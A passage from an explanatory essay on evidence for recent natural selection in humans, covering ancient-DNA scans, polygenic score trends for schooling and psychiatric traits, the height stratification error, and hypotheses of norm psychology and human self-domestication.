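The last column of the table compares the Bronze Age with the period before it. The team estimated selection separately in each period. They picked out the 5% of variants most likely to have been under stronger selection in the Bronze Age and the 5% most likely to have been under stronger selection earlier, then compared how much each set matters for each class of trait.

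Selection on blood and immune traits, cardiometabolic traits, biomarkers and the mixed class was stronger in the Bronze Age. These four results remain significant after correction for testing seven classes, which raises the required *Z* to about 2.69. Life history and reproduction passes the threshold for a single test but not the corrected one. Behaviour is exactly at the uncorrected threshold, so the evidence of an increase is very weak. For psychiatric traits, the estimate is close to zero, slightly in the direction of weaker selection.

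The earlier period includes the first farmers as well as hunter-gatherers, so the result doesn't show that selection increased when farming began. It fits better with later changes that the researchers suggest, such as larger populations, closer contact with animals or new diets. They found no significant further increase in any single class between the Bronze Age and the historical period that followed, only in the average over all 107 traits (*Z* = 2.10).

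The number of selected alleles surprised the researchers. If selection had been this widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years, many alleles would now be universal in one population and absent from another, but geneticists know of only a handful. One explanation is that the strength of selection keeps changing, so few alleles spread to everyone. Another is that selection became more common in the past 10,000 years as ways of life changed faster. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks favours the second explanation and says the scan confirms a model he and his colleagues proposed almost 20 years ago.

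The evidence that selection changes in strength is more direct. About a third of the favoured alleles are the ancestral versions. Another third are newer versions, but they arose roughly ten times earlier than they would have if their advantage had always been constant. In both cases, selection must have been weaker or have acted differently in the past. Colbran and colleagues also found that selection on the European milk variant was strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. Cultural change or a new disease could cause such shifts. The scan can't directly show whether selection was rarer 50,000 years ago, because its oldest DNA is 18,000 years old.

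### Polygenic scores that changed

The polygenic scores suggest that selection acted on mental traits, although the class comparison suggests it had little effect on them. Akbari and colleagues took the results of 563 GWAS in people of European ancestry and looked for sets of alleles that had similar effects on a trait and had changed in frequency together. They left out the HLA region so that a few immune genes with large effects could not dominate the results.

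They used three tests. In the score test, they calculated a polygenic score for everyone in the sample and measured its trend over time, again correcting for ancestry with genetic similarity. They expressed the trend per 10,000 years, in standard deviations of the score among living people. To check how large a trend could appear without selection, they recalculated each score 100 times using the same variants but choosing the direction of each effect at random. These randomized scores should not rise or fall consistently, so any excess in their trends showed how much the real result needed correcting.

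The direction test works the same way but counts only whether each allele raises or lowers the trait, not the size of its effect. The result therefore depends less on effect sizes, which researchers measured in modern people and which may have been different in ancient ones. In the correlation test, the team checked whether variants across the genome with larger effects on a trait also had larger selection coefficients.

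The tests use overlapping data, so they do not amount to three independent confirmations, and their results agree closely across traits. Even so, 44 of the 563 GWAS passed all three at a threshold corrected for the number of GWAS. Chance would rarely produce even one such result if the corrections for ancestry worked. The researchers highlighted 12 of the 44, and these are the results for skin colour and for the psychiatric and cognitive or social traits:

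| Polygenic score | Score test (standard deviations per 10,000 years) | Direction test (same units) | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 | +0.75 | +0.17 |
| Household income | +1.12 | +1.20 | +0.22 |
| Intelligence test performance | +0.74 | +0.70 | +0.13 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.15 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.18 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.15 |

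The standard errors in the score test are between 0.10 and 0.13, so even the smallest of these changes is almost five times its standard error. A change of 0.74 standard deviations is also large, since it would raise an average score above those of about 77% of people today.

In the score test, skin colour changed more than twice as much as any psychiatric score. The difference arises because this test weights each allele by its effect, so *SLC45A2* and a few other genes dominate the skin score. When every allele counts equally, as in the direction test, the evidence of coordinated change is about as strong for schizophrenia as for lighter skin, though the signs are opposite. The correlation test also gives similar values for the two traits.

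The researchers also measured how widely the evidence for each trait is spread over the genome. They ranked loci by a combination of effect on the trait, selection coefficient and allele frequency. They then removed the loci one at a time from the top, along with the DNA around each, and repeated the test after each removal until the trend was no longer significant. They had to remove 79 loci for skin colour, 584 for bipolar disorder, 825 for schizophrenia, and between 449 and 1,056 for intelligence test scores, income and schooling.

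These large numbers rule out the explanation that the trend comes from a few immune or metabolic genes that also affect the brain and were selected for another reason, because such a trend would have vanished after a few removals. They don't rule out selection on a different trait that shares many alleles with the tested one. They also don't show that the correction for ancestry was good enough, since an error in that correction could also be spread over the whole genome.

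Colbran and colleagues used a related method on 33 traits, but all but Alzheimer's disease were bodily traits, so their study doesn't check the psychiatric and cognitive results. They too found selection on skin colour in Europe. The two teams disagree about waist-to-hip ratio. Akbari and colleagues found a declining score, while Colbran and colleagues found that selection held the trait steady in women. Tests of polygenic selection can therefore give different answers even for a trait that is easy to measure.

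### Ability, illness and motivation

Taken at face value, the scores are evidence that selection changed how common some alleles that affect the mind are, but they are much weaker evidence about which mental traits it favoured. No one who lived before writing had years of schooling or a household income in the modern sense, and Akbari and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as evidence of selection on the exact trait measured in the GWAS.

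The team tested the cognitive and non-cognitive parts of schooling separately. Both gave significant evidence of selection, and the difference between them was not significant, so the tests didn't settle whether selection favoured ability or motivation. Selection may have favoured people who learned quickly, people who persisted, or people with some other trait that shares alleles with both.

The team also tested brain volume, which has a modest genetic correlation with schooling (0.26), and found no evidence of selection in any of the three tests. The early claims about *ASPM* and microcephalin rested on the idea that recent selection favoured larger brains, which this result does not support. If the increase in the scores for schooling and intelligence tests reflects selection on the mind at all, it must have some basis other than larger brains.

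None of the 12 highlighted traits is a drive or a value. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder can change what people want and how hard they pursue it, but they also affect perception, thought and mood. An allele that lowers the risk of a diagnosis doesn't necessarily change how strong a motive such as sexual desire or concern for status normally is. Smoking and income depend only partly on motives. A score based on a direct measure of a drive, such as how strongly people want children, would be more informative.

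Most of the increase in the scores for intelligence tests, income and schooling came before about 2,000 years ago, in a period that included the spread of farming, the arrival of the steppe herders and the growth of the first towns. The trends have been close to zero since. Unlike Evershed and colleagues in their study of milk, the researchers did not compare the scores with archaeological evidence of any particular practice. Even if selection caused these trends, its connection to culture is therefore still a guess.

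## Why selection on behaviour is hard to detect and hard to interpret

Polygenic scores for mental traits could have changed substantially even though the most strongly selected alleles have little to do with those traits. This would happen if selection acted on thousands of alleles at once, each with an effect too small for its own change in frequency to stand out. But small errors can also accumulate when thousands of tiny changes are added together, and such errors have already misled geneticists about height.

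### How much selection each allele would feel

Suppose that people one standard deviation above average on some trait leave a fraction *β* more surviving children than average people do. If one copy of an allele raises the trait by *a* standard deviations, its selection coefficient is roughly

$$s \approx a\,\beta.$$

If the polygenic score captures all the genetic differences that parents pass on, its average changes in each generation by

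$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = \beta\sqrt{h^2},$$

measured in standard deviations of the score. Here *h*² is the trait's heritability.

The score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years. At 28 years per generation, that is a rise of 0.0021 standard deviations per generation over about 357 generations. With a heritability of 0.5, *β* comes to 0.0029. People one standard deviation above average would have left about 0.3% more surviving children, or one extra child in every 340, a difference too small for anyone living at the time to have noticed.

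Akbari and colleagues treat 0.01 standard deviations as a plausible effect for a typical allele found in a GWAS. An allele with that effect would have a selection coefficient of 0.01 × 0.0029, or about 0.003% per copy. Outside the HLA region, the smallest coefficient among the scan's significant loci is 0.43%, or about 0.22% per copy, which is more than 70 times as large. To reach 0.22%, an allele would have to raise the trait by 0.73 standard deviations per copy, or 11 points on an IQ test, which is far more than any known common allele does.

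Under less favourable assumptions, the gap is smaller but remains. If the score captured only a tenth of the differences between people, the same shift would imply a coefficient of about 0.007%. The timing of the rise has a larger effect. According to the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an interview with Reich, most of the rise occurred between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. If all of it occurred then, selection would have been five times as strong during that period. With both changes, the coefficient is about 0.03%, or about a seventh of the smallest significant one.

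Suppose that selection favoured resistance to some infection just as strongly, and that one allele raised resistance by a standard deviation. Its coefficient would be 0.29% per copy, above the smallest one on the list. Equally strong selection on the two traits could therefore put the immune allele on the list and leave off every allele that affects test scores. Some immune alleles have coefficients several times higher than this, so selection on resistance to infection may well have been stronger too. But we can't tell from the list alone how much of an allele's coefficient is due to strong selection on the trait and how much to the allele's large effect on it.

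Another result from the scan fits this explanation. When Akbari and colleagues included variants with signals below the usual significance threshold, they did find that selected variants explained more than their share of the heritability of psychiatric traits.

### Why adding up alleles works

If each allele shifted a trait by 0.01 standard deviations and had a frequency of 50%, it would take 10,000 of them to account for half of the variation between people. A selection coefficient of 0.003% would raise each one from 50% to only about 50.26% in 10,000 years. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, drift would typically move each allele up or down by 6 or 7 percentage points over the same period. More ancient DNA would not solve this problem, because even if geneticists knew each allele's exact frequency in every century, they couldn't distinguish a rise of a quarter of a point from drift.

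The effects of selection add up across all 10,000 alleles because selection moves every one of them in the direction that raises the trait, while drift moves some in that direction and others in the opposite one. Selection raises the average of the trait by 0.52 standard deviations, or 0.74 standard deviations of the score. Drift typically moves the trait's average by only 0.13 standard deviations. The effect of selection on the whole score is therefore about four times as large as that of drift, although for a single allele it is only about a twenty-fifth as large.

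A polygenic test can detect selection that a scan of single alleles can't, because it adds up small effects across many sites in the genome. The test depends on knowing which allele at each site raises the trait, and on the errors in those estimates being unrelated to ancestry. If the estimates even slightly overstate how much the alleles common in one population raise the trait, the errors add up just as the effects of selection do and can be mistaken for them.

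### The mistake about height

During the 2010s, several teams reported that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. Northerners had higher polygenic scores for height, and the difference seemed too large for drift to explain. Most of these studies took their effect sizes from the GIANT consortium, which combined the results of 79 separate surveys, according to the 2021 review *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics*.

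Such a result can arise without selection. In a hypothetical GWAS, half the participants come from a northern country and half from a southern one. The two populations have the same genetic potential for height, but northerners are half a standard deviation taller because they ate better as children. An allele with no effect on height has a frequency of 52% in the north and 48% in the south. Because northerners are both taller and more likely to carry it, the GWAS will estimate that each copy adds 0.02 standard deviations of height, twice the effect of the truly causal allele in the previous calculation.

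Geneticists correct for this problem by adjusting for ancestry. If the correction removes 99% of the false effect, the remaining error might be 0.0002 standard deviations per copy, too little to matter in a study of any one allele. Alleles that are more common in the south would falsely appear to make people shorter, so both kinds of allele would raise the northern score relative to the southern one. With 10,000 such alleles, the score would put northerners 0.16 standard deviations ahead, or about a centimetre, even if the genetic difference were zero.

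Two teams tested the earlier evidence of selection on height with effect sizes from the UK Biobank, a single study of volunteers in one country. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, concluded that differences in ancestry had inflated the earlier estimates. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found that the evidence became much weaker or disappeared. They warned that corrections adequate for finding individual alleles may not be adequate for polygenic tests. Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg (2019), in *Why structure matters*, a commentary on the two papers, called for great care in interpreting any claim about human genetic differences that rests on GWAS data.

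Some selection on height may have been real. Siblings have the same ancestors, so ancestry can't explain why one is taller than another. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) compared siblings to re-estimate the effects of alleles on 25 traits, then tested whether alleles linked to greater height also showed signs of selection in the past 2,000 years. The correlation was 0.022 with ordinary GWAS estimates and 0.012 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.020) with the sibling estimates. The smaller figure is still evidence of selection for height, but it is a little over half the larger one, and their intervals overlap.

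### How the scan tested for the same mistake

Akbari and colleagues knew this history, since Reich had also co-authored the Sohail paper, so they used height as a test case for their scan. Before they corrected for ancestry, the height score had a trend over time with a *p*-value of $7\times10^{-159}$. After the correction the *p*-value was 0.21, so no significant trend remained. The correction can evidently remove a very strong false trend. It might also remove some of the signal of real selection, for example if selection had changed a population before it migrated into Europe, because the model would then attribute the change to ancestry.

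As a second safeguard, the team applied a correction based on scores with randomised effect directions, but capped it at the median across traits, a factor of 3.16 in *Z*². Some traits therefore got a smaller correction than their own randomised scores would have given. If schooling was one of them, its trend would still pass the score test unless its uncapped factor was above about 5.

Random directions can't reveal the error that spoiled the height studies, in which the effect estimates were themselves biased towards one ancestry. To check for this error, the researchers repeated the three tests on 31 traits using effect sizes from East Asian surveys. If Europeans with more steppe ancestry live where children stay in school longer, a European GWAS might wrongly link steppe alleles to longer schooling. An East Asian GWAS would not be expected to have the same bias, because ancestry has a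 different pattern among East Asians.

The team also repeated the tests for 34 traits with estimates from family studies. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of an allele at random. By comparing the copies that parents passed on with those they didn't, researchers can separate an allele's direct effect on the child from the indirect effect of the parents' genes on the home. They concentrated on schooling because its GWAS are the largest. The *p*-values for schooling were:

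| Source of the effect sizes | Score test | Direction test | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| European GWAS | $8.3\times10^{-7}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| East Asian GWAS | $7.3\times10^{-5}$ | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ | $3.9\times10^{-12}$ |
| Family studies, direct effects | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Family studies, indirect effects | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.009 |

The East Asian result is the best evidence that the schooling trend isn't a repeat of the height mistake. Schooling was the only one of the 31 traits to pass all three tests after correction for the number of traits, even though the East Asian surveys were typically less than a third as large as the European ones. The tiny *p*-value in the correlation test calls for some caution, because the result is stronger than the European one, when a smaller survey of a different population should normally give a weaker result.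 The team used different software for comparisons across populations, so the *p*-values in that column may not be directly comparable.

Across all 31 traits, the European and East Asian results correlated at 0.75 in the direction test and 0.81 in the correlation test, but only 0.43 in the score test. The score test depends most on the exact size of each effect, which can differ between populations. The weaker agreement in that test is a reason to put more weight on the direction of the schooling result than on its size of 0.63 standard deviations.

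The family results point the same way but are much weaker. Among the 34 traits, only schooling had a *p*-value below 0.05 in all three tests of direct effects. All three values were well above 0.0015, the threshold after correction for testing 34 traits. Because the tests use overlapping data, three values of around 0.02 provide little more evidence than one. If the tests agreed perfectly, chance would produce one or two such traits among 34 even if none had been under selection. The result still provides some evidence, because the team had a good reason to single out schooling in advance, but it isn't strong confirmation.

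Small samples are one reason the family-based evidence is weak. The median family study had about 13,000 participants, while the UK Biobank has around 490,000 of European ancestry. Larger family studies would probably do more to settle the question than additional ancient skeletons. They could also clarify the indirect effects, for which one of three tests was significant. That result could mean that selection acted on how parents raised their children, but it could also reflect differences in ancestry between families.

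The scan also had to exclude stabilising selection, which holds a trait near its present average and slowly removes the rarer allele at each place in the genome. Akbari and colleagues calculate that for an allele of typical effect, this would take 10,000 to 100,000 generations to matter, far longer than the period they studied. But if the most successful value of a trait changes, selection moves the population towards the new value within about 100 generations and then largely stops. The schooling and intelligence scores, which rose and then levelled off about 2,000 years ago, could have followed this course. A cultural change might have caused this, but so might a disease or a change in climate.

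### What other geneticists doubt

Geneticists who commented on the scan when it appeared generally accepted that selection had favoured at least some of its 479 loci, but were more divided over the rest. In The New York Times (2026), Sasha Gusev, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School who was not involved in the study, questioned its statistical methods and said the findings "still require a leap of faith".

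Graham Coop, who co-wrote the Berg paper on height, doubted the estimate of more than 3,800 cases of selection. He told The New York Times that the evidence weakens below the scan's main threshold, and that many of the alleles below it may have become more common for reasons unrelated to selection. His objection doesn't refute the polygenic results, because those tests don't need any single allele to be significant. But they depend on even smaller changes than the ones he distrusts, so they rely on the same correction for ancestry.

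Iain Mathieson's doubts are the most relevant to behaviour. He led the first large ancient-DNA scan in 2015 and, like Reich, co-wrote the Sohail paper. He told The New York Times that he was "less convinced by the evidence for polygenic selection" than by the evidence for individual alleles such as the one that raises the risk of coeliac disease. He named schooling as one of the traits with less persuasive evidence.

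The East Asian check resolves the most obvious form of this doubt for schooling, because European ancestry is unlikely to have biased the East Asian estimates. The evidence for trends in other behavioural scores is weaker. Schooling, income and intelligence-test performance share many alleles, so support for one indirectly supports the others, but none of the scores except schooling passed all three East Asian tests at the corrected threshold.

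### Which trait selection favoured

Schools did not exist for most of the period, so if the schooling trend is real, the alleles must have affected something else that mattered to survival or reproduction. Reich told The New York Times that whatever the alleles did in the past was very different from what they are linked to now.

One possibility has little to do with the mind. Akbari and colleagues found that the alleles behind the rise in schooling, income and intelligence scores overlap heavily with those behind a fall in traits related to type 2 diabetes, such as body fat. When selection changes one trait, it also changes any other trait that shares alleles with it. If it acts on the first trait alone, the expected change in the second is

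$$\Delta_2 = r_g\,\Delta_1,$$

where both changes are in standard deviations of the score. The genetic correlation *r*<sub>g</sub> runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the same alleles affect both traits.

The body-fat score fell by 1.04 standard deviations over 10,000 years. With a genetic correlation of −0.3 between body fat and schooling, selection on body fat alone would have raised the schooling score by 0.31, about half of the observed rise. A correlation of −0.6 would account for all of it. Selection on some mental trait could instead have lowered the body-fat score, or both trends could be side effects of selection on a third trait, such as health in childhood.

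Genetic correlations can also mislead. People tend to have children with partners who resemble them. If educated people also tend to marry slim people, alleles for schooling and for low body fat will end up in the same families even when no allele affects both traits. The researchers warn that this may have inflated some of their correlations.

The formula also helps to interpret the lack of a trend in brain volume. If selection raised the schooling score by 0.63 standard deviations and affected brain volume only through shared alleles, a genetic correlation of 0.26 means the brain-volume score should have risen by about 0.16. The standard errors for the scan's other traits are around 0.13, so the scan would probably have missed a rise that small. The lack of a trend is therefore evidence against strong selection for larger brains, but hardly any evidence against selection on learning or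 persistence.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to test for selection on schooling after removing the alleles it shares with body fat, and then test for selection on body fat after removing the same alleles. If only one trend remained, that trait would be the better candidate for the target of selection.

The direction of selection has also changed at least once. Akbari and colleagues cite a study of Iceland in which selection over the past century lowered the polygenic score for schooling. An allele that helped people raise more children in a Bronze Age village may lead people to have fewer in a country with universities and contraception. So we can infer little from a long-term trend about how selection acts on the same alleles today.

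### Change over time and differences between living populations

Some commentators have treated the scan as evidence about differences in intelligence between groups. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), from Anthropology & Primatology, describes an article that Emil Kirkegaard published nine days after the preprint appeared in 2024. He inferred that hunter-gatherers had been much less intelligent than farmers. But the scan's trends exclude differences associated with ancestry, and Europe's hunter-gatherers differed from the farmers who replaced them largely in ancestry. Comparing the two groups' scores directly would reintroduce the problem that undermined the height studies. It would also require assuming that alleles linked to test results in modern Britain had the same effects in foragers.

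The scan alone can't support comparisons between living populations. Even comparing two populations' scores requires knowing where each started and how much each changed, and the scan estimates only how much one population changed. It doesn't imply that people elsewhere started lower or changed less, and selection may have acted on them in similar ways. The New York Times reports that Akbari's team has analysed 1,862 ancient people from China and neighbouring countries, in work not yet published, and found that selection favoured some of the same variants there. The original study covered only Europe and the Near East because too little ancient DNA was available from other regions, a limitation that Colbran and colleagues also describe across the field.

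Even a reliable difference in polygenic scores would not establish a genetic difference in the trait. The scores predict less accurately in populations unlike the one in the original GWAS. Berg and colleagues advised caution about any claimed difference between populations until geneticists better understand the effects of ancestry. The essay from Anthropology & Primatology accepts that genetic ancestry is real and measurable, but argues that geneticists' controls, including family studies, count against genetic explanations of average test-score gaps between racial groups.

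Populations differ in many genes and many traits, but that doesn't establish that the genetic differences caused any of the trait differences, or in which direction a genetic effect would run. In the height example, the imaginary northerners and southerners differ in both genes and height, but food causes the whole difference in height. Turkheimer (2026), in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, calls it scientifically empty to argue from such differences alone, without polygenic scores, that some mental differences must be genetic. He compares this argument to the claim that life must exist elsewhere because the universe is so large.

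## Social motives that all living humans share

Most of the genetic methods described so far depend on differences between living people, or on changes in allele frequency within the period that ancient DNA covers, so they can't detect an allele that had spread to everyone before that period.

Many social motives may fall into this blind spot. People everywhere seem to feel shame, care about their reputation and get angry at cheats. If culture changed the genes behind these motives, most of the change probably came before living populations separated. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) dates the earliest of those separations, between the San of southern Africa and everyone else, to roughly 200,000 years ago.

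The gene *ADSL* shows how a scan can miss selection. It encodes an enzyme that helps to make purines, which cells need for DNA and for storing energy. Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*, describe two kinds of change that lowered the enzyme's activity after modern humans separated from Neanderthals. One altered the protein, and almost everyone now has it. The other is a group of changes that make the gene less active, and the best-studied of these has a frequency of 82% to 93% in every major population. The researchers estimated selection coefficients of 0.16% and 0.18% for two versions of the region that carry these changes. Yet the frequency in Europe has stayed at about 90% for the past 10,000 years.

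These results are compatible, because a scan of ancient Europeans could miss selection this weak even if it had never stopped. With an advantage of 0.17% per copy, an allele at 90% frequency would reach only about 94% in 10,000 years. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, drift would typically move it by about 4 points in either direction over the same period.

### Selection by punishment

If a band of hunters has a rule that everyone shares large game, a man who hides meat eats better that week, but the others may mock him, stop sharing with him or refuse to let him marry their daughters. If this punishment does him more harm than the extra meat does him good, people who learn the rule quickly and feel ashamed of breaking it will tend to leave more surviving children. Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture-gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, use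 the term norm psychology for the resulting set of evolved tendencies to learn a community's rules, follow them and react when others break them.

This mechanism would have affected both abilities, such as working out what the rules are, and drives, such as shame and the wish for approval. It also explains how fast-changing customs could drive slow genetic evolution. No single rule has to last for thousands of generations, as long as communities always have some rules and punish people who break them.

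Punishment can keep harmful rules in place as easily as useful ones, so it doesn't explain why so many norms help people cooperate. Richerson and colleagues propose that competition between groups explains this, because groups whose norms helped them to hunt, fight or raise children together would have outcompeted others. In their account, selection between groups acts first on culture, which can produce large differences between neighbouring groups more easily than genes can. Biologists are generally sceptical of explanations in which selection between groups acts on genes. In *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality*, Gintis (2011) attributes a taste for fairness, concern for others and the capacity for empathy to gene–culture coevolution.

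A related hypothesis is that humans domesticated themselves. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) defines self-domestication as an evolved reduction in reactive aggression without another species doing the taming. Reactive aggression is an immediate, hot-tempered response to a threat or provocation, unlike a planned attack. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with people having become slower to lose their temper while remaining very good at organised killing.

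Wrangham builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's argument that men bullied by a dominant male began to join forces and kill him. Once a group could safely kill its strongest member, it could kill anyone, so selfishness and troublemaking became dangerous too. Wrangham adds that language made such killings low-risk, because people could agree on a victim in secret and choose a moment when he couldn't fight back. As selection made people more tolerant, better at talking and more inclined to conform, these conspiracies would have become easier to organise, which would have strengthened selection for these traits.

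Even rare killings could have made people much calmer genetically. Suppose groups killed one man in 100 before he had children, and each copy of an allele for a calmer temper lowered a man's risk by a tenth. The allele would have had an advantage of 0.1% in men, or 0.05% averaged over both sexes. Wrangham dates the first signs of self-domestication to about 300,000 years ago, which is at least 12,000 generations. Over 12,000 generations, the allele would have risen from a frequency of 1% to about 80%. But this assumes that a hot temper had no benefits. If aggressive men also had more mates, selection for calmness would have been weaker, or selection could have favoured aggression.

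Chimpanzees also kill members of their own groups, so Wrangham has to explain why they didn't become as docile as humans. He reviewed 13 severe gang attacks on adult males, seven of them fatal. In four of the five attacks that observers saw from the beginning, the victim had come to his attackers, so they apparently hadn't hunted him down. The dominant male won in seven of ten cases. The male who led the attack typically became or remained dominant, so aggressive males benefited from these attacks. Among hunter-gatherers, by contrast, a group often chooses one person in advance, typically a relative of the victim, to ambush and kill him.

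Thirteen attacks are a small sample, and observers saw only the aftermath of three. Wrangham also acknowledges two larger gaps. Nobody has formally modelled when subordinates gain by killing a dominant male, who may be useful to the group, and nobody knows how often people executed one another in the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago.

### Young children and other apes

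If people have an evolved norm psychology, it should appear early in children and be weak or absent in other apes. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave toddlers and two other ape species the same tests. All three did about equally well at memory, logic and spatial reasoning, but the toddlers were far better at learning from others. Richerson and colleagues also conclude that chimpanzees are poor social learners compared with young children.

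Learning from others is an ability, so these results don't show a difference in motives. Studies of fairness and rule enforcement are more relevant. Wrangham cites experiments in which only humans gave up a personal gain to make an outcome more equal. Earlier studies suggested that chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys also objected to unfairness, but later work attributed their behaviour to other motives, such as trying to influence the experimenter. In a 2008 study by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues, three-year-olds protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game they had just learned. The children had nothing to gain by correcting the puppet, which suggests they cared about the rule.

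But three-year-olds have spent three years among people who correct them. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children learn much of human social thinking from culture, including how to imitate and how to work out what others are thinking. She compares these skills to reading, which becomes fast and automatic with practice even though writing is too recent for people to have evolved a specialised ability to read. If she is right, a large difference between toddlers and apes could come mostly from upbringing.

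Heyes still allows for some genetic change. She proposes that humans inherit a small "starter kit" that includes greater social tolerance, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning. Her view therefore challenges the idea that humans inherit abilities for handling norms more than the idea that they inherit social drives. Shame might also be partly learned, if children come to associate breaking rules with the fear or distress that follows punishment.

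Infants are useful to study because culture has had less time to affect them. Slate Star Codex quotes Henrich's account of experiments by Annie Wertz and Karen Wynn with infants aged 8 to 18 months. The infants hesitated to touch unfamiliar plants but readily touched unfamiliar objects. After an adult put fruit from a plant and similar items from an artificial object in their own mouth, more than 75% of the infants chose the fruit. When the adult put both behind their ear instead, the infants showed no preference. This is evidence that infants are prepared to learn from others about food, but it doesn't show that they are prepared to learn norms or feel bad about breaking them.

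### Faces, neural crest cells and *BAZ1B*

Bones provide some evidence for self-domestication. Domesticated mammals often have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than their wild ancestors, and many have white patches in their fur. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome. Wrangham points out that *Homo sapiens* developed smaller faces and molars and lighter skeletons after the species appeared about 315,000 years ago, and that human brains have shrunk in the past 30,000 years. *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* describes the anthropologist Brian Hare's version of the hypothesis, in which selection favoured friendliness within groups over fear and aggression, and the changes to the face followed.

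There is no direct evidence that early modern humans fought less. Wrangham cites a comparison that found skull injuries in about 5% of both Neanderthals and early modern humans. But hunting accidents can look like injuries from fights, and modern humans' lighter skulls may have broken more easily, so the comparison doesn't settle whether modern humans were less aggressive.

The leading biological explanation involves neural crest cells, which migrate through the embryo and help form the face, pigment cells and the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. If selection for tameness favoured animals with slightly fewer of these cells, or with cells that migrated more slowly, smaller adrenal glands could make the animals calmer, and shorter faces and white patches would be side effects. A shorter human face would then be indirect evidence of a calmer temperament.

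Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, looked for this mechanism in human cells. People who lack one copy of a stretch of chromosome 7 have Williams syndrome, which affects the face and thinking and often makes them unusually sociable. People with an extra copy have partly opposite changes in the face and behaviour. The researchers studied neural crest stem cells from people with typical and atypical changes in this region and found that *BAZ1B*, a gene in the region that influences many others, affects how the cells form and migrate. They then compared modern and archaic genomes and found that changes likely to affect gene regulation were unusually common in modern humans, both in *BAZ1B* and in the genes it influences.

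The cell experiments are good evidence that *BAZ1B* affects the neural crest, but much weaker evidence about how temperament evolved. Losing a copy of a gene can have a large effect even if smaller regulatory changes do not have a similar one, as with *ASPM* and microcephalin. Wrangham writes that neural crest cells form and migrate more slowly in modern humans than they would have in Neanderthals, but this is an inference from patients' cells and ancient DNA, because living Neanderthal cells are not available. The cell experiments also did not measure aggression. Niego and Benítez-Burraco (2019), in *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution*, interpret the syndrome as a "hyper-domesticated" form of human biology, but this assumes that the self-domestication hypothesis is largely right.

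Even in animals, the neural crest explanation is disputed. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, accept that domestication commonly changes behaviour, body size, brain size and colour, but note that the changes differ between species. For example, brains have shrunk by about 7% in domestic pigeons and about 35% in domestic turkeys, and not all domesticated species have floppy ears or shorter faces. The explanation also requires single alleles that affect several of these traits, and there is little direct evidence for them. In chickens, some traits first seemed to come from the same places in the genome, but further generations of breeding showed that they come from separate genes that lie close together.

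Supporters often cite an experiment begun by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, in which foxes selected for tameness also developed other features of domestic animals. Johnsson and colleagues reply that the foxes came from stock that was already domesticated, and that some of these features were present before the experiment began. They also question studies that find many neural crest genes among those under selection. These genes have many other functions, and there is no good statistical model of how many would appear among the selected genes by chance.

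Other critics dispute whether the shared traits are evidence of selection for tameness. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, argue that the similarities arose because domestication changed how animals compete for and choose mates. On this account, a smaller face could evolve because males fought less over females, rather than through selection for tameness.

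In *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, McCall (2025) found that population density had the strongest influence on the mating systems of recent hunter-gatherers. Density affects how easily people find partners, and marriage patterns affect how intensely men compete for women. He therefore proposes that changes in population density, rather than language or new weapons, led to less aggression and lighter skulls.

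McCall's main objection to Wrangham is about timing. Estimates for the origin of language run from the early history of our genus to about 50,000 years ago, so language could have appeared long before or long after faces began to shrink. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, made similar tools and produced beads, but kept their heavily built faces. If they also had language, language alone can't explain the difference in faces. Human faces also kept becoming less heavily built after the last ice age, when everyone already had language.

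Wrangham thinks self-domestication has continued to the present at an increasing rate. If so, some of it should have happened during the period that ancient DNA covers, which makes that part of the hypothesis testable. But none of the 12 polygenic scores highlighted in the West Eurasian scan measures reactive aggression, so those results neither support nor contradict his claim.

### Protein changes since the Neanderthals

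Comparisons with Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group of humans, can reveal some of the genetic changes that all living people share. If all living people have one version of a protein and these relatives had another, the change probably became common after the lineages separated, which Ju and colleagues date to about 600,000 years ago. *FOXP2* is not a candidate because Neanderthals had the same two changes to its protein as living people.

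Few genes have protein changes that almost all living people share and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals lacked. *Reduced purine biosynthesis in humans after their divergence from Neandertals* (2021) counts about 100 such genes. Tajima and colleagues use a list of 61 changes, based on a broader sample of living people. Such lists depend on whose genomes researchers include. A change in *TKTL1*, which may affect how many neurons form, seemed specific to modern humans in European data, but later surveys found the supposedly Neanderthal version in 0.03% to 0.2% of living people. Lists of protein changes also omit changes that affect only when or how strongly a gene is active, a kind that *ADSL* also has.

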